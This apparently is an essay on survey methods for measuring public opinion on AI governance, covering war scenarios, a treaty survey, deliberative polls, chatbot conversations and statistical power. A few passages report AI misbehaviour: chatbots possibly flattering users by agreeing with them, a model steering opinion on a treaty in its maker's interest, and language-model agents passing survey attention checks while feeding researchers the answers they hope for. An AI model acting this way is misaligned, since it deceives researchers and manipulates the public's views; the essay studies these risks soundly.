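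Much larger studies show how much force people will support in an imagined war. Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) adapted the American decision to bomb Hiroshima to an imaginary war with Iran. In the scenario, as described in War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, Iran had started the war and killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president could order a ground invasion that would probably kill another 20,000 Americans, or bomb a major Iranian city. Depending on the version, the bombing was a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, or a conventional attack that would kill 100,000.

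Fewer than half of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million civilians to continuing the invasion. But just over 59% said they would support a president who ordered the strike, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. Sagan and Valentino concluded that most Americans do not hold a firm taboo against using nuclear weapons or killing civilians.

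Critics reply that the scenario and the questions helped to produce this result. OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* reports that support for a strike fell when people answered questions about law and ethics first. 38 North's *A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (2019) argues that a similar survey about North Korea told respondents too little about diplomacy and deterrence, so some may have assumed that war was inevitable. One supporter of a strike put the chance of retaliation at 10% with a strike and 100% without one. Those odds would make striking first easy to defend, but they came from that person's reading of the scenario.

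Such decisions depend on facts that hold only inside the scenario. Suppose that a respondent considers Chinese control of superintelligent AI twice as bad as the war that a strike would start, and assumes that a strike would prevent it. If *p* is the chance of Chinese control without a strike, then striking looks better when

2 × *p* > 1

or in other words when *p* is above 50%. Unanimous advisers and a deadline of a few days may persuade the respondent that *p* is 80%, and they authorize the strike. A general question about cooperation then returns them to the real world, where they may think that *p* is 5%. Nothing in the scenario was evidence that such a crisis will happen, so the respondent has no reason to revise that 5%.

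The same attitude can also lead to opposite decisions. A person may strongly prefer a joint project to a race and still order the strike, because the scenario begins after cooperation has failed. Another with the same preference may refuse because a strike could start a nuclear war. Both could conclude that countries should reach an agreement before anyone faces that choice. Other readers may decide that China would break any agreement. If the scenario makes some people more supportive of cooperation and others less, average support may barely change.

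The strike question probably measured views on military force more than views on AI governance. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries for *Beyond Killer Robots* and found more support for military AI among hawkish respondents, who are readier to see force as legitimate or necessary. If American conservatives are more hawkish than liberals on average, they would be more likely to authorize a strike whatever they thought about sharing control of superintelligence. Support for military AI was also higher among people who saw greater risks in AI. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that some respondents may see military AI as a strategic necessity. A crisis that makes AI seem more dangerous could therefore increase some people's desire for military strength and other people's desire for an agreement.

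## What balanced arguments and group deliberation change

Respondents who played the president in the war scenarios heard only from advisers who wanted a strike, and readers of the arms-race articles mostly heard one side of an argument. In structured deliberation, people hear the case for and against a policy before they give their view. Researchers organize this in three main ways:

| Procedure | What participants do | Comparison group |
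|---|---|---|
| Public consultation survey | Read a briefing and opposing arguments alone, then answer | None in the University of Maryland's AI surveys |
| Deliberative poll | Read a briefing, discuss it in small groups, question experts, and answer the same questions before and after | People who answer without taking part |
| Conversation with a chatbot | Discuss a policy with a language model for about ten minutes, and answer before and after | People who talk to the chatbot about travel |

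### A treaty on large-scale AI, step by step

The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, designs surveys that put people in the position of a policymaker. In February 2024 it surveyed 3,610 registered voters online, and 77% of those asked favored an international treaty on large-scale AI. The Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains the full text of this item. The researchers split the sample at random into thirds and gave the item to two of them, or about 2,400 people. Each respondent went through these steps:

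1. A general briefing on what AI can do, its benefits and the concerns about it.
2. Several proposals for rules within the United States, most of them with arguments on both sides.
3. A briefing on large-scale AI. Some experts fear that highly autonomous programs could escape human control and cause massive harm, while others call these fears unrealistic. More than half of the AI experts in one survey saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes.
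4. The proposal. Member countries would agree on rules, for example that people can always shut a program down, and an international agency would inspect large AI projects. The text compared this to treaties on nuclear and biochemical weapons.
5. An argument in favor. AI problems cross borders, AI could even "go rogue", and no country can prevent such harm alone. This convinced 85.4%.
6. An argument against. The agency would have sweeping power to inspect private businesses, which would violate national sovereignty and invite abuse. This convinced 57.9%.
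7. A rating from 0 (not at all acceptable) through 5 (just tolerable) to 10 (very acceptable). Two-thirds (66.7%) gave the proposal a 6 or higher.
8. The final question, on which 76.6% were in favor and 22.9% opposed. Support was 84% among Democrats and 71% among both Republicans and independents.

The shares who found the two arguments convincing add up to 143.3%, so at least 43% of respondents found both convincing. Since only 22.9% opposed the treaty, at least 35% found the argument against it convincing but did not oppose it. A person can consistently see the force of an objection and still think the danger matters more. But "convincing" is also an easy answer to give, because respondents rated each argument separately and never had to say which was better. The difference is clearer in the share who found each argument "very convincing", which was 47.5% for the argument in favor and 21.8%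 for the argument against.

In *Large bipartisan majorities favor government regulation of AI*, Kull, Lewitus and Thomas interpret the survey as showing that Americans are wary of regulation but more wary of unregulated AI. The treaty results fit that description, although some support was lukewarm. The share in favor was about 10 points higher than the share who rated the proposal above 5, so at least about one respondent in ten favored a treaty they had just rated as tolerable at best.

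The final question also left out the proposed inspections and agency, asking only about working with other nations to "create an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs". In their report on the survey, Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024) nevertheless describe the result as support for an international organization with "intrusive powers". Respondents had read about the inspections shortly before, and many presumably had them in mind. Still, someone who liked the idea of a treaty but disliked foreign inspectors could easily have answered "favor".

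A more serious gap is that the argument against the treaty covered sovereignty but not the risk of rivals such as China getting ahead. The same survey did include a version of that objection, to a treaty against autonomous weapons. Respondents read that countries that refused to sign, or signed and cheated, would gain an advantage, and 54% found the argument convincing. Support for the AI treaty was 77% after respondents read the sovereignty argument, but it might have been lower if they had read about China instead.

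The researchers took the proposal partly from *Governance of Superintelligence*, a 2023 post by the AI company OpenAI, but replaced "superintelligence" with "large-scale AI programs". The briefing described highly intelligent programs that people might be unable to control, which is close to superintelligence, but "large-scale" alone could equally describe a chatbot with millions of users.

### What the answers would have been without the arguments

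Everyone who got the treaty question had read both arguments first, so the survey can't show whether or how the arguments changed support. The researchers randomly divided the sample into thirds to spread the proposals across it, but they could have used the same split to leave the arguments out for one third.

Ordinary polls are a poor substitute for that missing group. Voice of the People, an organization that publishes the Maryland results, lists several of these polls on its website. In one, by the University of Massachusetts Amherst in April 2025, 58% of respondents agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, 17% disagreed and 24% did neither. The Maryland researchers found 72% to 81% support for four proposals on decision-making AI and a new federal agency, but their final questions had no middle option. Among people in the Massachusetts poll who took a side, 77% agreed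 (58 / 75), about the same as in the Maryland survey. The higher support in the Maryland survey could therefore come entirely from the answer options rather than the balanced arguments.

In 2026 the Program for Public Consultation asked almost the same treaty question without any briefing or arguments. Its *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026) lists the question as one of seven short items on AI, after 36 questions on other subjects. According to Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), the surveys covered 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, and large majorities of both parties favored a new federal agency for AI. In 2024, 74% favored such an agency after reading four arguments about it. Majority support for the agency evidently doesn't depend on the arguments, though they may still change the size of the majority.

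Comparing the 2024 and 2026 results cannot show how much the briefing and its arguments change opinion, because much happened in AI between those years and voters in competitive states are not a sample of the whole country. The program could measure the effect by asking half of a single sample the short version of the question and giving the other half the full briefing. Researchers could see which part of the procedure matters by adding two more groups, one that reads the briefing without the arguments and one that reads the full briefing and discusses the arguments.

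The 2024 survey includes an accidental experiment on whether considering one treaty makes people more favorable to another. Of the two thirds of respondents who answered the AI treaty question, one third had just considered the weapons treaty and its four arguments, and the other had not. The University of Maryland has posted the survey's data under the title *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. If the file records which third each person belonged to, anyone can check for this effect. The two groups also saw some different proposals on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) and AI training data, which could also explain a difference, but the weapons treaty came immediately before the AI treaty question.

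### Why support for a weapons treaty fell from 81% to 74%

The weapons treaty would ban weapons that use AI to fire without a human decision, and a UN agency would inspect members' weapons. In 2024, 81% of respondents favored it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports 74% support in a survey of 1,202 adults from July and August 2025.

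If both surveys were simple random samples, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3 points. But the 2024 survey covered registered voters from one company's online panels, while the 2025 survey covered all adults, from several other panels. In 2025 the researchers also offered a Spanish version and added marital status and home ownership to the weighting. Any of these changes could have shifted the results toward people with different views on treaties.

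Comparing support for the other proposals in both surveys helps show how much the change of sample mattered. A sample less keen on regulation in general would have supported all of them less.

| Proposal | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests for AI that makes important decisions | 81% | 79% | −2 |
| Government audits of such AI | 77% | 78% | +1 |
| Disclosure of how companies trained it | 72% | 74% | +2 |
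| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | −4 |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83% | 80% | −3 |
| Treaty against autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% | −7 |

Support for the five domestic proposals fell by about 1 point on average, 6 points less than support for the treaty. A general dislike of regulation in the new sample cannot explain this difference, so either opinion about the treaty changed or the new respondents differed in some way that specifically affects views on treaties.

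The party figures offer some support for the second explanation. In 2025, support was 75% among Republicans and 77% among Democrats but 74% overall, so it must have been below 74% among people who belonged to neither party. In 2024, it was 78% among independents. Only the 2025 survey included adults who have not registered to vote, and they probably make up more of this group than of the parties. However, support among Democrats also fell by 8 points, which is hard to attribute to people without a party.

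The arguments' persuasiveness also changed between the surveys. In 2024, the two arguments for the treaty convinced 89% and 77% of respondents, and the two against convinced 54% and 60%. A year later, arguments for the treaty convinced 74% to 81%, and arguments against convinced 60% to 64%. These shifts could reflect a real change of mind about the risks of such weapons, or of giving them up. If the 2025 data record who was registered to vote, analyzing only registered voters would remove one difference between the surveys.

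### Deliberative polls on AI

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it. Organizers first survey a random sample of people. The participants then read balanced materials, discuss them in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Afterward, they take the same survey again.

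A control group answers the questions without deliberating. If it does so at both times, the organizers can estimate the effect of deliberation as

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

Suppose average support for an AI treaty, on a scale from 0 to 10, rises from 5.0 to 6.2 among participants and from 5.1 to 5.5 among controls. The estimated effect of deliberation is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 points. Subtracting the controls' change removes the effect of anything that moved both groups equally, such as news of an AI accident that week. This method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without deliberation, which is a safe assumption when people are randomly assigned to deliberate but a weaker one when they volunteer.

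In October 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a national deliberative poll on AI regulation with 202 participants and a control group of 273, and a smaller one in Colorado with 52 participants and 67 controls. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, participants discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, for example in hiring, health care and housing. They also considered the legal duties of the companies that build and use such systems. The poll did not cover generative AI (the kind behind chatbots), superintelligence or a treaty.

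An earlier forum on chatbots, held in 2023, involved the technology company Meta. Its 393 American participants considered how human-like chatbots should be and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them. The most international question was whether chatbots should draw on the perspectives of international organizations even when these conflict with local or national ones. That question concerns what chatbots tell users, so someone could want a chatbot to quote the World Health Organization and still want their own country to control the technology.

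These polls therefore give no figure for considered support for international control of AI, but they do offer evidence on how deliberation changes opinions in general. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) reanalyzed four American polls from 2019 to 2023, including the Meta forum, and found that the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by an average of 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They also cite earlier research in which participants learned facts about the issue and their average opinions changed substantially. In that research, deliberation also brought the parties closer on complex policies, though not necessarily on issues tied to people's identities.

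An AI treaty is a complex policy, and Democrats and Republicans lean in opposite directions on international coordination. Deliberation could therefore bring the two parties closer without changing average support, so a deliberative poll on a treaty would need to report each party's results as well as the average.

A citizens' assembly is similar, but its members usually meet for longer and end by voting on joint recommendations. On AI, they could write conditions that a pollster hadn't thought of, such as joining a treaty only if China accepts the same inspections. But 80% support in an assembly is not comparable with 80% in a poll, because the members vote on a text they have already amended to suit themselves.

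### Discussing a policy with a chatbot

A conversation with a language model costs far less than bringing hundreds of people together. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether such conversations influence opinions in a desirable way, using deliberative polls as their standard. They recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person rated proposals on one of twelve topics from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models then in wide use, and rated the proposals again. The 65 proposals came from the four deliberative polls, and about half concerned chatbots.

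The researchers randomly assigned about a quarter of the participants to talk about travel instead. This comparison group was especially useful for the proposals on chatbots, since talking to a chatbot for ten minutes might change people's opinions of chatbots whatever the subject. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. The participants who discussed a policy sent 6.6 messages on average.

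About 44% of them said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on political proposals and 1.30 points on those about chatbots. These averages ignore the direction of change, so they do not show how far average opinion moved. Some of the movement would have happened anyway, because people rarely give exactly the same rating twice.

Hewitt and colleagues compared the chatbots with deliberation using the net change in average opinion on each proposal. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. The link was statistically significant for both the political proposals (*p* = 0.02) and those about chatbots (*p* = 0.01). There was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel, so it seems to have come from discussing the policies. There were no reliable differences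 between the six models, even though participants liked some much better than others.

However, the chatbot conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points in the deliberative polls, but after the chatbot conversations it rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the others. The rise was not clearly larger than in the travel group (*p* = 0.07). The gap between the parties shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the chatbot conversations (+0.03). The researchers suggest that chatbots may flatter users by agreeing with them more than a political opponent would, but they did not test this.

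A chatbot can move opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll without getting people to deliberate. It could shift opinion towards nuclear power by giving accurate facts about safety or by making an exaggerated claim, and the average would look the same. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than the poll did, in which case a shift in the opposite direction would be an improvement.

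The topic of controlling advanced AI would add a further difficulty, because the companies that make the chatbots would have to obey any treaty. A model that talked people out of supporting one would serve its maker's interests, whether or not anyone intended it to. The experiment included models from American companies and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Repeating it with a proposed treaty between the United States and China would show whether the models have the same influence when their makers have a stake in the answer.

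### Do these procedures reveal considered opinion?

Supporters of deliberation argue that people answering an ordinary poll on an unfamiliar subject are guessing, and that polling them after they receive balanced information shows what they think once they have considered it. This argument is attractive for superintelligence because many respondents have never thought about who should control it. Critics raise objections about who attends, what participants read and how they influence one another.

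Organizers choose at random whom to invite, but the people invited decide whether to accept. The response rate was 7.9% even for the 2025 Maryland survey, which people could complete alone at a computer. A deliberative poll requires more time and a willingness to discuss politics with strangers. Organizers can weight the participants to match the population in age, education and party, and can check whether their initial opinions were typical, but they cannot easily check whether participants are more open to persuasion than people who did not take part. If participants are more open, the change in their opinions overstates how much the rest of the public would change theirs.

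Researchers could randomly select participants from the people who have agreed to attend and use the rest as the control group. The comparison would then be fair, but the results would still apply only to people who are willing to deliberate.

The objection about briefings is harder to answer. The Maryland researchers had experts from each side review their texts, which should catch errors and weak versions of an argument but doesn't settle which arguments belong in the briefing. Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can choose the materials for a deliberative poll from "a 'view from nowhere'". In the AI treaty item, for example, each text may have been fair to the argument it presented while the omission of the argument about China favored the treaty. A debate on superintelligence also has more than two sides. Some people oppose an inspection treaty because they want no limits, and others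 because they want a complete ban.

Researchers could measure how much the selection of arguments matters by randomly varying which ones people hear. If support for a treaty were 77% after an argument about sovereignty and 62% after one about Chinese cheating, both groups would have heard two sides, and neither figure would better represent the public's considered view. If the figures were 77% and 75%, the worry about briefings would matter much less.

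Group pressure is a problem only when people deliberate together. A confident speaker or a clear majority may lead others to go along with a view they don't hold. Deliberative polls reduce this risk by asking each participant to fill in a questionnaire at the end, while a citizens' assembly that must agree on recommendations is more exposed to it.

People in the chatbot experiment had no group to please, yet their average opinions moved in much the same direction as those of people in deliberative polls. This indirect evidence makes it unlikely that group pressure alone explains which way opinion moves. Group pressure could still explain why opinions in the polls ended up closer together, which did not happen with the chatbots. Meeting people who disagree may have helped participants understand them, or it may have made participants reluctant to stand out, and either would narrow the spread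 of opinion. Asking participants again in private a few months later would help tell these explanations apart, because agreement that people expressed only to fit in should disappear once the group has gone.

Part of the dispute is about what a poll is for. A government deciding whether to negotiate an AI treaty may want to know which objections still trouble people after they have heard the replies, and a deliberative poll is well suited to that. A senator who has to vote on the treaty next month faces voters most of whom have read no briefing and will hear about the treaty from their own party. An ordinary poll probably better predicts how those voters will react, even if few of them have thought about the treaty.

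## What sample size and the answer scale allow an experiment to detect

An experiment can fail to detect that a message, a set of questions or a debate changed people's minds if too few people take part or if most of them start near one end of the answer scale. The two experiments on guided questioning and an imagined crisis, with 39 and 40 people, probably had both problems.

### Power with 20 people per group

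Statistical power is how often researchers would get a significant result if an effect were real and they ran the same study a huge number of times, as EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power* explains. Most recommendations for power fall between 80% and 90%, according to UCLA OARC, a statistics service at the University of California, Los Angeles.

Take 40 people split evenly, and measure everything in standard deviations, so that the treatment effect is *d*. The difference between the two averages has a standard error, its typical chance error, of

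√(2 / 20) = 0.32

The 2 is there because both averages are uncertain. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, researchers call a difference significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction, which here means 0.62. If the true effect were exactly 0.62, chance would push about half of the estimates below that line, so power would be only 50%. For 80% of the estimates to clear the line, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

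0.62 + 0.84 × 0.32 = 0.89

A correction for small samples raises this to 0.91. An experiment with 40 people reliably detects only effects of about *d* = 0.9 or larger. It would miss an effect of 0.60, the size Klein and colleagues found when they replicated the disease problem, more than half the time.

Rearranging the calculation gives the number of people needed:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

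The 1.96 limits false alarms, and a stricter test at the 1% level would use 2.58 instead. The 0.84 limits missed effects, and 90% power would require 1.28. Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. An outcome on which people differ less needs a smaller sample, because the same change in points is a larger *d*. J-PAL, a research center that runs field experiments on poverty, includes this relationship in its guide to power. Rounding 15.7 up to 16 gives Lehr's equation, one of the rules of thumb in Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists*.

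| People per group | Effect detected 80% of the time (*d*) | The same in points, if the standard deviation is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 390 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 1,570 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

Calling a study "well powered" makes sense only if the effect is specified. The Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful Myths* lists failing to do this first among common misconceptions. Zhang and Dafoe's experiment with four news articles had about 500 people per group, which gave it 80% power for an effect of 0.18 but only about 35% for an effect of 0.1. It could therefore easily have missed a small rise in support for cooperation with China.

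### Answers near the top of the scale

In the two small experiments, agreement that no single country should have sole control over superintelligent AI averaged above 6 out of 7. Suppose that the control group averaged 6.1, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Only 0.9 points remain above that average. An exercise that closed half of the distance, which would be an impressive result, would raise the average by 0.45 points:

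*d* = 0.45 / 1.2 = 0.375

With 20 people per group, researchers would detect this about one time in five. They would need about 110 per group to detect it four times in five.

The smallest effect that an experiment with 20 people per group can reliably detect is 1.1 points, which would raise the average to 7.2, above the scale's maximum of 7. This slightly overstates the problem, because answers clustered near the top of the scale vary less. An exercise that moved everyone to 7 would probably still produce a detectable effect, but few exercises do that.

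People who already answer 7 cannot give a higher answer, even if they go from fairly sure to certain. If half of the control group answered 7, the other half must have averaged 5.2, and their answers would have to rise by an average of 0.9 points to raise the overall average by 0.45. The guided questions faced a similar limit at the bottom of the scale. They were meant to reduce trust in any single controller of superintelligence, but that trust already averaged about 2 on a scale that starts at 1.

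A ceiling can also create false differences between groups. If an exercise moves everyone halfway from their starting answer to the top of a scale that ends at 7, conservatives who start at 5 gain a full point, while liberals who start at 6.5 gain a quarter of a point. A careless reader would conclude that the exercise works mainly on conservatives.

### What a null result permits

With 20 people per group and the same standard deviation, the 95% interval extends about 0.77 points either side of the estimate:

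2.02 × 1.2 × √(2 / 20) ≈ 0.77

The 2.02 is the small-sample counterpart of 1.96. Even if support had been exactly equal in the two groups, the data would be consistent with an exercise that raised support from 6.1 almost to the top of the scale, or one that lowered it to 5.3. It would be fair to say that we did not detect an effect, but not to conclude that the exercise has no effect.

To support the second claim, researchers need an equivalence test. They assume that the effect is large enough to matter and see whether the data contradict that, whereas in an ordinary test they assume that there is no effect. Before seeing the data, they choose the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.3 points. They then check whether the estimate is significantly below +0.3 and significantly above −0.3, which requires the 90% interval to lie entirely between those limits.

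The two tests can agree or disagree, as four invented results show:

| Estimate and 95% interval, in points | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.3 points? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (−0.72 to 0.82) | No | No | The experiment cannot tell |
| 0.05 (−0.10 to 0.20) | No | Yes | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 0.15 (0.05 to 0.25) | Yes | Yes | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |
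| 0.60 (0.40 to 0.80) | Yes | No | There is an effect, and it is large enough to matter |

An experiment with 40 people could hardly ever demonstrate equivalence (the second row), because its 90% interval would typically extend 0.64 points either side of the estimate. Even with an estimate of zero, the interval would cross the limits of 0.3 points. If the exercise had no effect, about 275 people per group would give an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence. Coleman and colleagues' experiment with the threatened city was large enough to pass with these limits.

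### Ten conservatives and ten liberals

Splitting a small sample into groups makes the results for each group less precise. If the strike decisions in the crisis experiment came from ten conservatives and ten liberals, one liberal answering differently would have moved the liberal figure by ten percentage points.

The gap between liberals and conservatives on the strike was large enough to detect even with ten people on each side, but the finding that their attitudes towards cooperation were indistinguishable is much weaker. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% interval for the gap in attitudes towards cooperation extends about 1.1 points in either direction, so conservatives could have been a full point less favorable than liberals without the difference reaching significance.

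Establishing whether the exercise worked differently on liberals and conservatives is even harder, because it means comparing two uncertain treatment effects. The standard error doubles, so the sample has to be four times as large to detect a difference of the same size. Researchers need about 780 people in total to detect an average effect of *d* = 0.2, but about 3,100, half from each camp, to detect a gap of 0.2 between the effects on liberals and conservatives.

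### Why small studies exaggerate

Low power hides real effects and inflates the ones that researchers find. With 20 people per group, an estimate has to exceed about *d* = 0.64 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2, the experiment will reach significance about one time in ten, and every significant estimate will be at least three times too large. These estimates will average almost 0.8, about four times the true effect, and around one in twenty will point in the wrong direction.

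Much quantitative political science research is underpowered. In *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2022) collected 16,649 statistical tests from about 2,000 articles and judged each against the average effect in its research area. The median test had about 10% power. One in ten tests reached 80% power, whereas methodologists they surveyed had guessed, on average, that 43% would. Among significant results in the expected direction, the typical estimate was three times the average for its area, and 15% of all significant results had the opposite sign.

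Journals prefer significant results, which tends to make those averages larger than the true effects and the power figures too high. Power also varied greatly between research areas, so the median is a poor guide to any particular experiment on AI. It is still a reason for caution about the 42-person pilot study of the war scenario, because an effect is most likely to be exaggerated when the result from a small sample barely reaches significance.

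### Inattentive people and automated respondents

The calculations so far assume that everyone reads the text and answers honestly. If 20% of a sample clicks through without reading, a true effect of 0.2 shrinks to 0.16, and detecting it takes about 610 people per group instead of 390. Random clicking also pulls averages towards the midpoint. If attentive people averaged 6.3 on a 7-point scale and one respondent in ten clicked at random, the published average would be about 6.1.

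Since 2025 researchers have also worried about automated respondents. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that a respondent built on a language model could complete surveys and pass nearly all the standard attention checks. It could also work out what the researcher hoped to find and give answers that confirmed it. Westwood acknowledged that nobody has precisely measured how common such respondents are.

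Two preprints have since tried to measure this, with very different results. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms and detected automation in 11% to 16% of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer of those from each other platform. Even these looked more like older kinds of survey bots than language models. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of participants failed the AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

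The disagreement may arise partly because the tests detect different things. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who ask a chatbot for help, programs that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and programs that operate undetected inside a managed panel. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. A test based on the style of the answers could also flag people who ask a chatbot for help, which would raise the count.

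Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the panel company Prolific paid for the study with the low figures and employs two of its authors. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not released its detection tool to them. One author of the reply to Westwood also works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. But their suspicion that humans are the bigger problem has outside support. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes people abroad with little English who fill in surveys for money and whose answers look like a bot's.

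Chatbot use is a particular problem for surveys about AI, because someone who asks a chatbot how to answer a question about who should control superintelligence may submit the chatbot's opinion instead of their own. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, says that reported use of language models approaches one third in online jobs that involve a lot of writing, and that the results can look human while carrying the model's distortions.

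Researchers can screen for all of this, but they should do it before respondents read the experimental text. Removing people afterwards can leave the groups with different kinds of people, as may have happened in the 2024 experiment with long news articles.

### Do respondents try to please the researcher?

People who have just answered a series of leading questions about trust can probably guess what the researcher hopes to hear. A demand effect occurs when they change their answers to help the researcher, without changing their minds.

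Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this with more than 12,000 participants and five well-known experiments. One of them asked people whether they would allow a white supremacist rally, with or without a reminder about free speech. The researchers told some participants nothing about the purpose and gave others a hint or the full hypothesis. In one version, they told different groups to expect opposite results. They then compared the treatment effects:

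demand effect = effect among people told the hypothesis − effect among people told nothing

The difference was indistinguishable from zero. Only 33% of participants who were not told the hypothesis could pick it from a list of six or seven, and many who had read it still could not. The researchers then offered a 25-cent bonus for answers that fitted the hypothesis. The bonus increased one treatment effect by 14 percentage points and another by about 5 on Mechanical Turk, but changed nothing on the panels of the survey company Qualtrics.

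A less comforting explanation for these results is that participants may fail to please the researcher simply because they are not paying attention. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, attributes this explanation to a researcher named Sood. If it is right, participants will also miss much of the message being tested. Mummolo and Peterson themselves write that many people assigned to a treatment remained, in effect, untreated.

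On their most pessimistic assumptions, people who guess the purpose would inflate an effect by two or three percentage points. That matters little for an effect of 18 points, but some of the effects of messages on views of AI policy are no larger than three. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) tried to shift people's answers in eleven standard economic tasks by manipulating what they thought the researchers wanted, and estimated bounds that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. The paper fairly calls typical demand effects modest, but the clearest effect in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment was only about 0.15 standard deviations. A more recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

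### Better designs for the same money

Recruiting thousands of people is expensive, and some design changes improve precision as much. The most effective is usually to measure the attitude before the treatment as well as after, so that researchers can subtract the part of each later answer that the earlier one predicts. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, this removes 64% of the variation in the later answers (0.8²), and about 140 people per group can give the same precision as 390 without the earlier measurement.

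Researchers used to worry that people asked the same question before and after a treatment would stick to their first answer or guess the experiment's purpose. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs that repeat the question with ordinary ones. Their preprint, *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, reports that precision rose substantially across six studies, with little or no bias. A later team repeated the comparison with six classic experiments and 13,163 American adults, and reached the conclusion stated in its paper's title, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*. For the guided questions on superintelligence, asking for the first rating a few days earlier would make that rating harder to remember and repeat.

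Using several questions for each attitude also helps, because a single answer depends partly on mood and on how the person reads one phrase. Suppose half of the variation in one item is such noise. A true effect of 0.2 then looks like 0.14, and researchers need about 785 people per group to detect it. Averaging four equally good items reduces the noise to a fifth of the variation, and researchers then need only about 490 people per group. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, found that research on AI attitudes makes too little use of validated measures. One practical consequence is that experiments need more people to detect the same effect.

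Researchers still need items on which people start near the middle, because none of this creates room at the top of the scale. Answers to "Would you support a joint international project if it delayed new American AI systems by two years?" would probably average well below 6, leaving room for both increases and decreases. But such an item measures willingness to give something up for cooperation, and an exercise might leave that unchanged even if it made people like cooperation more.

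Preregistration means publishing the main question, the analysis and the rules for excluding people before collecting the data. It stops researchers from trying one outcome after another until something is significant, though it does not increase statistical power. It is also the natural place to record the limits for an equivalence test, because researchers who have already seen the result can choose limits that suit it.

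The control group can read a placebo text, which is as long as the treatment text but on another subject. Both groups then spend the same effort, and researchers can apply the same attention rules to each. In a test of the imagined crisis, the control group might play a president who faces a hurricane. If the groups' answers still differed, the excitement of making decisions in an emergency would be a less likely explanation.

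A follow-up survey some weeks later shows whether a change has lasted, but it requires a larger sample at the start. If 60% of participants come back, researchers who want 390 per group at the end have to recruit 650 per group. They also have to check that the same kinds of people dropped out of both groups, because a frightening scenario might lead the people it affected most to skip the follow-up.

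## Why effects are often small and differ between studies

A large sample and a scale that leaves room for answers to shift make an effect easier to detect, but they don't make it bigger. Battiston and colleagues surveyed more than 11,000 people about AI and the economy, and their most effective statement raised demand for government action by only 6.7 percentage points. The small effect is puzzling because few people have settled views on AI policy, and unsettled views should be easy to change.

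### Answers without settled opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by tossing a coin. Suppose that a share *k* of people have a fixed opinion and everyone else picks one of two sides at random. Then

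share taking the same side twice = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 2

For this to equal 65%, *k* has to be 30%, so seven in ten would have no real opinion. Converse also found that people's 1956 answers on whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business predicted their 1958 and 1960 answers about equally well. This also suggests guessing, because people who gradually change their minds move further from their first answer over time, while people who guess are as consistent after four years as after two.

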